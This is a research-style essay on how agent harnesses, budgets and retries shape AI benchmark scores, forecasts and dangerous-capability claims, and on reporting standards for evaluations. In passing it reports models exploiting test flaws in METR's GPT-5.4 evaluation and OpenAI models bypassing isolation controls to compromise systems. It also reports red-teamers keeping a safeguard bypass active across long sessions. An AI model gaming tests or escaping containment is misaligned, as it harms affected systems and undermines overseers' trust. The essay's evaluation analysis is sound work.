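METR published its next major update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Agents depend more on their harness's memory in such tasks, so a result from the older suite is weak evidence about performance on the new one.

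### Better harnesses are also progress

Forecasters shouldn't simply subtract harness gains, because software that lets an agent do more also lets its users do more. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why training may not make this software redundant. A model may be able to carry out every step a harness assigns to it, yet a model of the same size may be unable to represent the whole computation internally.

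Harnesses can also lead agents to use better methods. In a case study of CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing published research, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they diagnosed and fixed the cause of a problem, but only 67.8% when they abandoned the original code and rewrote it. Codex made direct fixes 82% of the time, compared with 49% for the benchmark's own harness, CORE-Agent. Harder problems may lead agents to rewrite code, so the harness may not explain the whole difference in success.

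Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such gains, the compute-equivalent gain. For a model trained with compute C and then enhanced, they estimate C′, the training compute needed to reach the same performance without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved performance as much as five times the training compute would have.

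Davidson and colleagues expressed each technique's gain as the increase in training compute that would improve a benchmark score by the same amount. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5. LATS, an early agent method, had a gain of more than 10 on the programming test HumanEval, but cost about 80 times as much to run. Asking a model to think step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, at about ten times the running cost. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. Some of the techniques also retrain the model, so the overall figures don't measure harnesses alone. A gain of 10 on one test is also worth less than ten times the training compute, which usually improves performance on many tasks.

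*HarnessX* (2026) measures the gains directly by having an automated system revise the harness while the model stays the same. Scores rose in 14 of 15 model-benchmark combinations, by 14.5 percentage points on average and by up to 44. On SWE-bench Verified, the gains were between 10.9 and 18.2 points. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained most on several benchmarks, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that stronger models will gain as much. The results come from the best round of revisions, which makes them prone to the selection error described in the previous section.

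*Harness-Delta Attribution* divides this kind of gain into detected overfitting, the effect of extra compute at test time, and a remainder, which is an upper limit on the improvement that could carry over to other tasks. A forecaster should leave out the overfitting but may want to keep the effect of extra compute, since anyone who can pay for the compute gets a real capability.

### Why a forecast needs two series

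One series of agent results should keep the harness fixed, so that its slope reflects changes in the models. A second series should use the best harness available at each date, to show what people could do with AI at the time. The gap between the two is an estimate of how much improvements in harnesses have added to performance.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified that Guo and colleagues collected show what goes wrong when a forecaster mixes the two:

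| Series | Earlier score | Later score | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: SWE-agent with added tools | 49.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 73.2% (Claude Opus 4) | 24.2 points |
| Fixed: mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 76.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 24.0 points |
| Highest open-source score listed | 53.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in PatchPilot) | 77.6% (Claude Opus 4 or 4.5 in OpenHands) | 24.0 points |
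| Mixed: weak harness, then strong | 33.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SWE-agent) | 77.6% (Claude Opus 4 or 4.5 in OpenHands) | 44.0 points |

The mixed series rises almost twice as much as the others, even though every score in it is a real result. The other three agree closely partly by coincidence, because they cover different models and periods. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so some of the difference between the early scores may come from the model.

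Forecasters need both the fixed-harness series and the best-harness series. A fixed harness eventually becomes outdated, as ARC-AGI-3's did when it deleted reasoning that newer models depended on, and its scores then start to understate what the models can do. A best-harness series can rise because developers spent more on engineering or on each attempt, and that spending may not keep growing. Evaluators can replace an outdated harness without breaking the fixed series if they run several models in both the old and new harnesses, as METR did when it moved to Inspect. They should publish the overlapping results so that forecasters can see whether the change affected all models equally.

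### How to word a forecasting question

Forecasters often compare a prediction with a published score without checking which harness the prediction assumed. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench for that summer. In August, the forum user tdko judged progress well below this trend because the best score was 75%, but named no harness for either figure. The shortfall was ten points, and Epoch AI found that changing the harness could move GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points. The 75% may already have come from a strong harness, in which case the prediction was too high. Still, a formal forecasting question would have needed to specify in advance which harness counted.

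ARC-AGI-3 would have caused a clear dispute. Under a question that asked only whether a model would score 90% by the end of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% would mean yes and its 62.7% would mean no. A better version would be:

> By the closing date, will ARC Prize publish a score of at least 90% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3 for a model in its Standard harness? Scores from a Provider Adapter harness, the public games or a developer's own tests do not count. The harness must be the version in use when this question opened. If ARC Prize retires that version before any model reaches 90%, the question is void.

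A second question could allow any general-purpose harness that ARC Prize accepts. Forecasts on both questions would separate expectations about models from expectations about harnesses.

A question about METR's time horizon also needs a rule for cheating. Of Sol's three estimates, one falls below Cotra's 24-hour forecast and two are far above it. The wording could be:

> Will METR publish a 50% time horizon of at least 24 hours for any model by December 31, 2026? The estimate must use the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and a harness METR chose, and must count detected cheating as failure. The question resolves based on the point estimate. METR's general warning about long horizons does not disqualify an estimate, but a statement that this particular estimate is not robust does.

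The warning matters because METR considers all measurements above 16 hours unreliable on these tasks. Without that last sentence, forecasters could disagree about whether any result above 24 hours would count.

For games, the question should list the help that the agent may have:

> Will a language model finish Pokémon Red by the closing date when its only information about the current state of the game is the screen image, it has no human-written pathfinding tool, and nobody changes the harness after the game begins?

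To settle this question, someone would need the harness's code and a log of the run, not just a video.

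## What must a dangerous-capability claim say about the harness?

A poor choice of harness can spoil a forecast, but it matters more in tests of dangerous skills, such as breaking into a computer network or helping to make a biological weapon. AI companies cite these tests when they argue that a model is safe to release. Testers need only one harness to show that a model can do something dangerous, but to show that it can't, they have to consider every harness a capable misuser might build. A low score in a weak harness is therefore little evidence that the model lacks the skill.

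### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

Let B(M, H) again be the score of model M in harness H, and let D be the score at which the capability becomes dangerous. Now consider all the harnesses that a particular kind of misuser could obtain or build. The two claims are:

- Can: B(M, H) ≥ D for at least one of these harnesses.
- Cannot: B(M, H) < D for all of them.

Testers can try only a few harnesses, so the best score they find is a lower bound on what the model could achieve. A claim that a model "cannot" do something dangerous therefore needs a margin m, with the best score plus m still below the threshold D. The testers also have to explain why no misuser's harness would add more than m to that score. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy from METR, asks for "appropriate safety margins" along with state-of-the-art elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can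 do).

Suppose the danger level is 50% and a model scores 40% in a bare loop. In the coding experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a fuller harness added 8.5 to 13 points. A 13-point gain would take this model to 53%, so the testers could not rule out the danger. If they had already used the fuller harness, a smaller margin below the danger level might be enough to rule it out.

Gertler and colleagues cite a case in which testing with only one harness could have been very misleading. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of 50 programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved one task (2%) in OpenCode and six (12%) in Cursor, a commercial coding product. The sixfold ratio is uncertain because the counts are so small, but a tester who used only OpenCode might have reported that the model was almost incapable of the work.

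Too few attempts can also hide a capability. The UK AI Security Institute tests agents on a simulated network called Cooling Tower. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed this test in three of ten attempts, which is enough to show that it can do so in this harness. Every other model failed all ten attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. For 100 failures in a row, the success rate that would produce such a streak 5% of the time is 3%. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

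A claim that an agent can do something dangerous needs less evidence than a claim that it cannot, but testers have to explain where the expertise came from. Suppose a security specialist writes the stages of an attack into the harness and the agent completes them. This shows what a specialist can do with the agent, but a beginner might make no progress with the same model. Testers should state who built the harness, what expertise they had, how long they worked on it and whether the harness contained hints about the target. A second score from a general-purpose harness would show how much the agent depended on the specialist's help.

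The success also has to be genuine. OpenAI reports that METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 at first gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes exploited flaws in the tests, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to about six hours.

A single success also does not show that the agent is reliable, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out. Its researchers tested 14 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. An attacker who can retry unnoticed may need only one success, but an attacker with a single chance needs an agent that works nearly every time.

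### How testers draw out a capability

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main elicitation techniques. Testers write prompts that encourage planning, give the model tools such as a command line or internet access, generate several answers and pick the best, and build harnesses in which copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research that estimates such techniques improve performance about as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute.

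Under its protocol, researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study and fix obvious failures before the main test. They also record techniques that didn't work. These records matter for a "cannot" claim because they let readers distinguish a team that tried 30 approaches from one that stopped after the first.

How far testers should go depends on the misuser they have in mind, because misusers differ in their technical skill, their knowledge of the field and the computing power they can afford. "A capable attacker" is too vague to guide a test. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, is more exact. It defines one group of outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Testers who adopted this definition would have to ask what harness such a team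 could build, and could not credibly substitute one employee's week of work on prompts.

Testers can also overdo elicitation by tuning a harness to the test questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of ten members including the UK, the US and the EU, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends setting aside two to five tasks for exploration, then using 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. This is a rule of thumb, and with 50 tasks it might leave as few as ten for the final score. Failing all ten would prove as little as ten failures do on Cooling Tower.

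Tuning the harness on the test tasks usually inflates the score, so a claim that an agent has a dangerous capability could be false. If the inflated score is still far below the danger level, the tuning somewhat strengthens a claim that the agent lacks the capability, provided that the tasks represent the real threat.

The claim must also describe the model's safeguards. If a model refuses dangerous requests, a low score may reflect those refusals rather than what the model could do for someone who got past them. Developers often test a version with few or no safeguards for this reason, but removing safeguards can also damage the model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, whose reporting standard appears below, point out that on two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, the version of o1 with safeguards scored higher than the one without. Developers who test both versions don't have to guess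 which is stronger.

A harness can affect what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised some of the company's own systems and those of third parties. Gertler and colleagues cite OpenAI's preliminary finding that a production harness and system prompt can reduce the measured tendency to attack such systems more than 100-fold. This finding is useful evidence about a product that runs in that harness, but it does not show that the model has lost the ability to carry out such attacks. Someone who controls the harness and wants to misuse the model could leave out whatever restrained it.

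### What more budget and a better harness add

The UK AI Security Institute's budget experiment shows why a single score can't be treated as the upper limit on an agent's capability. The institute places an agent on a simulated network with several machines and weaknesses, gives it an objective and lets it look for the whole attack path without human help. The score is the average number of steps the agent completes, so partial progress counts.

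The tenfold increase in budget described earlier, to 100 million tokens, raised performance by up to 59%. If this is a relative gain, an agent that completed ten steps with the smaller budget would complete about 16 with the larger one. Another tenfold increase with the same proportional gain would bring it to about 25. The gains had not levelled off, so the test gives no reason to place the limit at 100 million tokens, though the growth may not continue.

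Older models may level off sooner. Epoch AI used the institute's 100-million-token results for every model except GPT-4o, which had stopped improving well before its 10-million-token limit. Testers can therefore say more about GPT-4o's limits in this harness than about those of newer models. But a flat curve shows only that more tokens don't help in that harness, and the agent might improve again in one with better memory.

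OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's simulated networks with compaction than without it. Compaction helps the agent remember what it has already discovered, which it has to do on long attacks. Someone misusing the model could get this help by choosing a product that includes compaction, so a test without it would underestimate the risk.

Custom harnesses can also defeat safeguards. In another test of GPT-5.5, experts at the UK institute used Codex to build a harness that kept a safeguard bypass active throughout long sessions. The bypass worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied. A test with single prompts could have missed how useful the bypass was in a long task. However, OpenAI warns that testers can exaggerate a threat by allowing an unrealistically large budget, which is another reason to specify the attacker first.

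### What existing guidance asks evaluators to report

OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators bases its advice on the type of claim. To establish a capability, evaluators should use the strongest credible harness, tools and budget. To compare models, they should use a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest credible attack available to the specified adversary. If performance is still improving when the test ends, OpenAI says the report should call the result "only a lower-bound estimate".

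*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in the documents that companies publish with new models. For each criterion, it sets a minimum and a higher level for full credit. NIST, the US national standards institute, announced draft guidance called AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026). The guidance covers both models and agents. The table compares these documents with the International Network's guidance and the EU code.

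| Guidance | What it asks for | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "the model, reasoning setting, tool access, harness, and safeguards"; turns, tokens, retries, time and cost | Does not ask for harnesses that evaluators tried and rejected |
| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | Minimum for agents: "the agentic scaffolding used or how it was developed"; full credit also needs "resource ceilings" | Covers only chemical and biological benchmarks |
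| NIST draft AI 800-2 | Documented test settings, shared evaluation details and qualified claims | Voluntary |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | "which settings were tried, which were discarded", and why | Leaves the design of agent harnesses to other guidance |
| EU code of practice | State-of-the-art elicitation that matches likely misusers | Allows developers to share elicitation techniques with regulators instead of the public |

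STREAM has the most detailed requirements. At the minimum level, a company has to list its elicitation methods, including prompts, sampling, tools and any harness. If the harness is open source, naming it is enough. For full credit, the company must describe the methods in great detail and give the maximum time or tokens. Another criterion covers which safeguards were active, whether testers tried to bypass them and how hard they tried.

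STREAM also calls for results under other important test conditions, or a statement that there are none. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model that scores 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% with more scaffolding, a larger budget and the best of five attempts. A reader who saw only the first figure would badly underestimate the model. The example doesn't separate the effect of the larger budget from that of the extra attempts.

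NIST's draft is less specific about what counts as dangerous, but it covers the whole testing process. According to Princeton University's description, the draft recommends that evaluators document the test settings, consider publishing results for individual tasks and qualify their conclusions. It also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Transcripts are especially helpful for judging claims that an agent "can" do something, because they can show whether it solved the task, exploited a flaw in the test or followed a hint in the prompt.

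The EU code sets a standard for testing as well as reporting. It defines elicitation as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the main duty: companies that sign the code must minimise the risk of underestimating a model, and their elicitation must match both the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model. It lists scaffolding, tools and computing budget among the means. The code uses "state of the art" for methods that go beyond accepted best practice.

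OpenAI's guidance also says that evaluators of its models should run at least one baseline in Codex, so that they don't rely only on a stripped-down interface. This makes it harder to miss a capability that ordinary customers already have. But Codex is a programming product, and a specialist might build a stronger harness for another field. Testers should therefore also compare their score with the best published result for the same model and test before claiming that a model "cannot" do something. If someone else's harness scored much higher, they need to do more work to support that claim.

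OpenAI also suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing different companies' models on coding. That use is more questionable because OpenAI develops its models to work with Codex. Its commercial interest is less of a concern in tests of dangerous skills, where a higher score is bad news for the company.

Company reports published before these documents fell well short of them. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. At least one report met 16 of the 23 applicable criteria in part or in full. None gave full details of its elicitation or specified what evidence would disprove its conclusion about dangerous capabilities. If a report gives neither detail, readers of a claim that a model cannot do something have to trust the company's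 judgment about how hard it tried.

Reed and colleagues also show how a test format can hide progress. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. On a harder version that asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer scores alone would support the claim that o3 was no more capable than o1.

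### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and called its hacking ability "a leap". According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human direction. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing to secure their own software. Most outsiders therefore had to judge the claim without running the model.

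Some commentators doubted that the model deserved all the credit. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who complained that the conditions of the discoveries and the role of humans were unclear. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, reported views ranging from fears of hundreds of billions in damage to the argument that small open models could do similar things "with the right setup". Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put himself at 50/50, although he had been accused of alarmism.

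Epoch AI's June review clarified the argument by distinguishing between discovering a flaw and developing an exploit, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence for a leap is much better for exploit development than for discovery. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval, 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval, one to five months).

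The benchmarks behind this index differ in how many attempts they allow. Some score a single try per task, while others count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 tries succeeds. This makes it hard to say what the index means for an attacker with a given budget. The differences matter less for ranking models, as long as each benchmark treats every model the same way, but outsiders can't always check that. For example, Epoch could not confirm how the security company XBOW ran its test.

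Results from CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, illustrate both kinds of claim. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview completed 29.2%, and its successor, Mythos 5, completed 36.7%. If Anthropic used the same harness for all three, these figures are good evidence that the models improved. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%, and the makers of the test told Epoch that scores from different companies were comparable. But without details of the harnesses and the number of attempts, the zeros are poor evidence that those two models could not complete the attacks.

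Part of the disagreement arose because different versions of the model shared a name. Anthropic had tested an early version, but the one it gave to Glasswing partners in April was much stronger. The early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, so people who saw no leap were often right about the version their sources covered.

The model's contribution to discovery is much harder to separate from that of the rest of the project. At 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws disclosed was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it, or about 3.6 times the baseline, in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. An older model might have produced a similar increase if the organisations had searched at least 3.6 times as much code or repeated their searches that much more often, although the flaws would become harder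 to find as the search went on.

The organisations' staff also had to choose which code to search, check whether the reported flaws were real and decide which ones to fix. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the latest models had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing in under three weeks. Those models included some from OpenAI, so the claim doesn't isolate the contribution of Mythos Preview. It also gives little evidence of how much of the time saving came from the people and software directing the models.

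The startup AISLE said that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This suggests that older models were already good at discovery, but the strength of the evidence depends on what AISLE's models were given. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is far easier than finding it among millions of lines, so a harness that narrows the search removes much of the difficulty.

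The other evidence comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and made four false reports. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that "this setup" was better than earlier tools, which is a judgment about the whole system, not only the model. Because people have audited curl's code so heavily, it may have had few flaws left for anyone to find. Epoch therefore goes too far when it takes the case as a sign that earlier AIs had found everything Mythos Preview would have found.

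In independent testing, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The result supports a claim that the model can attack vulnerable test networks, but does not establish what it could do against stronger defences with a better harness.

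The institute's Cooling Tower results are also weaker evidence that Mythos Preview outperforms another model than that it has the capability. If the two models had equal success rates and three successes in 20 attempts between them, all three would be Mythos's by chance about 10% of the time. The case for a leap in exploit development is strong because several benchmarks show it, including newer ones on which no model was close to the maximum score.

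Measuring Mythos Preview's contribution to discovery would require running it and an older model in the same harness, on the same code and with the same budget. The useful results would be the number of confirmed flaws per dollar and the hours people spent checking reports. Epoch suspects that Mythos Preview's practical advantage is mostly fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws are serious. If so, the hours spent checking would reflect much of the model's value that a count of discoveries would miss.

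### Keeping the harness secret without hiding the evidence

Publishing a complete harness would let other researchers repeat the test, but it could also give a working tool to people who would misuse it. The danger depends on whether the capability comes mainly from the harness or the model. If the sceptics were right that small open models could match Mythos Preview with the right harness, the harness would need the most protection, because anyone could combine it with a downloaded model. If the capability came mainly from a restricted model, the harness would be less useful on its own.

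A developer can redact sensitive passages from its published report to protect details such as attack plans and methods of bypassing safeguards. But this also lets the developer decide what outsiders may know, and a passage about weak elicitation could disappear along with the dangerous ones. Redaction is especially damaging to a claim that a model "cannot" do something, because the removed details may be the only evidence of how hard the testers tried.

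Without describing how an attack works, developers can usually publish the token budget, the number of attempts and harnesses, the testers' expertise, the hours they spent and whether scores were still rising. McCaslin and colleagues provide sample text for an invented report in which a team spends 240 hours trying 47 techniques for getting around a model's refusals. The text doesn't describe any of the techniques, but readers learn far more from it than from a statement that the team tested the safeguards. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether the techniques were strong or mostly trivial variations.

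To verify a dangerous-capability claim, someone independent has to inspect the harness. STREAM allows developers to leave sensitive details out of a public report if they give them to a third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from it. The EU code similarly suggests that companies can show their results are reproducible by "securely releasing to the AI Office" their elicitation techniques, test code and data. The AI Office is the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI.

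The quality of an inspection depends on access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the EU code's requirements for outside evaluators, which include access to the model's internal activity, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. Evaluators must not depend on the company financially or managerially. But a company may go without outside evaluators if it has shown that its model is comparably safe to an earlier one, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could be a serious gap if few organisations have the necessary skills.

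An inspector's statement should specify what the inspector saw, whether they reran the test, how long they had and whether they found a stronger harness. Writing only "We reviewed the evaluation" would add very little. The UK institute learned more about GPT-5.5 by building its own harness to attack the safeguards than it could have by reading OpenAI's description of them.

The amount of inspection needed depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model can do something dangerous, an inspector can check the harness for hidden help and watch the model succeed once, or a few times if reliability matters. If the claim is that it cannot, the inspector should get the model, the developer's best harness and a fixed budget, and try to beat the developer's score. The public statement can then give the highest score either team reached and the effort each put in, while the harness stays private.

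## What should a report contain, and who can require it?

Independent inspectors can check a few claims about dangerous capabilities, but they will never check most published scores, so readers depend on what the publisher reports. Several groups of researchers have proposed standard reporting forms, and each form omits something that another includes.

### The proposals compared

Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark submission to include a seven-layer "harness card". Execution covers where the agent runs, its network access and its limits on steps and time. Tool covers the tools and the format of error messages. Context covers what the model receives as input and what the harness stores, summarises or retrieves. Scheduling covers the loop, the retries and the stopping rule. Observability covers the logs, Verification covers the checks on the agent's work, and Governance covers permissions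 and the points where a person must approve an action.

The paper includes a short completed card for H₃, the fullest harness in its experiment. The card lists a context limit of 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps and up to three retries after a failed tool call. The longer specification in the appendix lists a limit of 200,000 tokens for H₁, the bare loop, so the harness that scored best had the smaller context window. Neither document records whether the agents had network access, though this is one of the card's minimum disclosures. The gap is serious on SWE-bench Verified, because Liu and Han found that agents with internet access often downloaded the official fix.

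Zhang and colleagues would add a small crossed comparison to the card. Besides the variances and ranking reversals, they would report how strongly the harness's effect depends on the model:

η² = SS(interaction) / [SS(interaction) + SS(error)]

Here SS is a sum of squares from an analysis of variance, and the error is the variation between repeated runs of the same model and harness. A value near zero means that changing the harness helps every model about equally. They warn that the figure tends to be too high in small grids. They also propose measuring how often an agent recovers from an error within a set number of steps, but did not do so in their own experiment.

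The five fields that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used for their audit can also serve as a reporting template. A full mark means a competent reader could try to repeat the run, not that the experiment was sound. The fields require the date of the run because a company can release a new version under an existing model name without telling anyone. They also require the rule for combining attempts, such as an average or a best-of-n. Older forms don't cover these details because a model card describes a trained model, a datasheet describes a dataset, and the machine-learning reproducibility checklist is mostly about training.

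Gertler and colleagues designed their portable specification for harnesses that change, and it has 15 mandatory fields. Twelve describe a release of the harness, including its version, its model, its permissions and the parts that may change. The other three describe a single run, covering its starting configuration, every material change and its final state. Each change is recorded with the old and new values, who or what requested it, and whether anyone authorised it. As an illustration, Gertler and colleagues filled in the specification for Claude Code from its public documentation. They had to leave the three run fields empty because the product does not produce those records.

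*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model*, a framework from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, separates the model and the scaffold from the "world", including the workspace and the knowledge available to the agent. Its template has four headings: identity, policy, budget and trace. Applying the framework to public claims that AI systems had solved open mathematical problems showed that the reports lacked information needed to distinguish the model's contribution from the environment's. The "world" category would be useful for reporting results such as Anthropic's 30-hour formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, because it would include any existing formal proofs the agent could use.

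*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes another minimum standard, which also covers agents that act on live websites or control physical machines. It separates tasks the agent attempted from those it completed, those it completed within the rules, and those an outsider verified. The table compares it with the three proposals that list their fields in detail.

| | Harness card | Audit schema | Portable specification | World-acting standard |
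|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Not on the card | Model, settings and date | Model and version for each role | Exact model and reasoning budget |
| Harness version | No field | Version or commit | Version and release date | Not specified |
| Memory | Detailed | No field | Detailed | Included |
| Attempts | Retries within a run | Rule for combining attempts | Retries within a run | Repeated trials and retries |
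| Cost | Limits only | Tokens, tool calls, time and money | Limits only | Cost and time |
| Changes during a run | No field | No field | Every material change | Not specified |
| Human help | Planned approval points | No field | Who requested and authorised changes | How often people intervened |
| Number of harnesses tried | No field | No field | No field | No field |
| Comparison run | Separate crossed comparison | No field | No field | Single-agent baseline for teams of agents |

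All four cover the tools and the rules for stopping or retrying in some form, but they are weakest on human help and selection. Planned approval points would not reveal that Joel Zhang added a boulder tool while Gemini was playing Pokémon. The portable specification would record the new tool, but it might miss a one-off message such as his instruction to stay on one floor of the Rocket Hideout. The world-acting standard would count both if the developer reported them honestly.

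None of the four has a field for the number of harnesses the developer tried, so even a complete and accurate card for the chosen harness would not show whether it was the first attempt or the fiftieth. Choosing the best of ten harnesses on 100 tasks can add 7.5 points by luck alone. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure may not stop developers from picking the harness that gives their model the best score.

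### A core list

A usable form has to be much shorter than all these proposals combined. Nine items would have prevented most of the misreadings described in the earlier sections:

- The exact model, its effort level and the date of the run. If a second model answered some of the tasks, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when safeguards blocked Claude Fable 5, the report should name it and count those tasks.
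- The harness's version, with its code or a fixed reference to the code. Without a version, even specialists mixed up two stages of the Gemini Plays Pokémon harness.
- What the harness reads, remembers and decides for the model. "Minimal" described a harness with a text map in one paper and a harness with raw pixels in another.
- Any content made for the task, such as hints, examples or hand-written tools. The official harness for TAU-bench Airline contained examples from the test itself.
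- The number of attempts and harnesses tried, and how the developer picked the winner. Schema's 95.35% on ARC-AGI-3 included reruns of the games on which it had scored below 80.
- The budget and the actual cost. A 300-turn limit held GPT-5.6 Sol to 5.5% on a test where a similar run that hit fewer limits scored 11.5%.
- Every human intervention during the run, including restarts and messages to the agent. For First Proof, OpenAI's staff suggested strategies to retry and picked the best of several attempts.
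- The exact set of tasks, including any that the evaluator dropped. The claim that Sol had beaten Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 compared scores from two different sets.
- A second run of the same model in a simpler harness. The other eight items describe the help the agent had, but only a comparison can show how much that help was worth.

A developer should be able to answer "none" or "unknown" to any item in the report. If the developer leaves an item blank, a reader can't tell whether nobody intervened or the developer didn't record the interventions.

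### The list applied to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%

GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of the list because an unusual amount of information about it is public. The table draws on ARC Prize's announcement, testing policy and documentation, and on OpenAI's launch post.

| Item | Public information | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | GPT-6 Astra at high effort; published September 3, 2026 | Exact version tested; date of the run |
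| Harness version | Provider Adapter; open-source testing repository | Version of the code behind this score |
| What the harness does | Supplies the grid as text; keeps private reasoning; compacts long conversations | What compaction kept and when it started |
| Task-specific content | OpenAI says the two settings do not specifically target the test | Full prompt; whether anyone adjusted the settings on the public games |
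| Attempts and selection | One scored run at each of six effort levels; highest published | Abandoned runs; other harnesses tried |
| Budget and cost | $18,817 at retail prices | Limits on spending or turns |
| Human intervention | None reported | Whether anyone restarted a run after a technical failure |
| Task set | Semi-private set of 55 games | Whether any game had changed since April |
| Simpler harness | 54.8% at the same effort; 62.7% at best | Score with only one of the two settings |

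The six runs in the adapter cost $118,336 in total, but the headline gives only the cost of the one selected. The choice mattered little here, since all six scored at least 96.7%. On a test where scores varied more between effort levels, a reader would need the cost of all the runs.

ARC Prize could probably fill in some of the missing details in a few minutes. Its software uses a public configuration file for each model, so ARC Prize could publish the code version beside the score. The contents of the agent's memory are harder to report because ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves. It can state only that OpenAI's system carried something forward. OpenAI gives a limit of 175,000 tokens for its July experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's run may have used a different limit.

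A report should list retries even when the score comes from a single run, because they don't count as actions under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the harness asks the model again after an invalid structured reply. A model that often needed retries could therefore get the same score as one that never did. The announcement doesn't report how often Astra needed them.

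Even the score has more than one published value. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's live post gave 99.99%, while ARC Prize's table and a later copy of the post give 99.9%. The difference is trivial, but a dated list of corrections would have explained it.

Most of the filled entries come from ARC Prize, and OpenAI's launch post alone would leave much of the table blank.

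### Objections to disclosure

Companies have a commercial reason to keep harnesses private. TNW points out that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell them as separately priced products. Gertler and colleagues respond that a public record need not contain source code or private prompts. A developer can publish only a hash of each file, like the container digests that Moghadasi and Ghaderi wanted, and show the file itself only to authorised inspectors. Gertler and colleagues compare this to the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that a US executive order made part of federal software security. Such lists made software supply chains easier to audit even though disclosure was partial.

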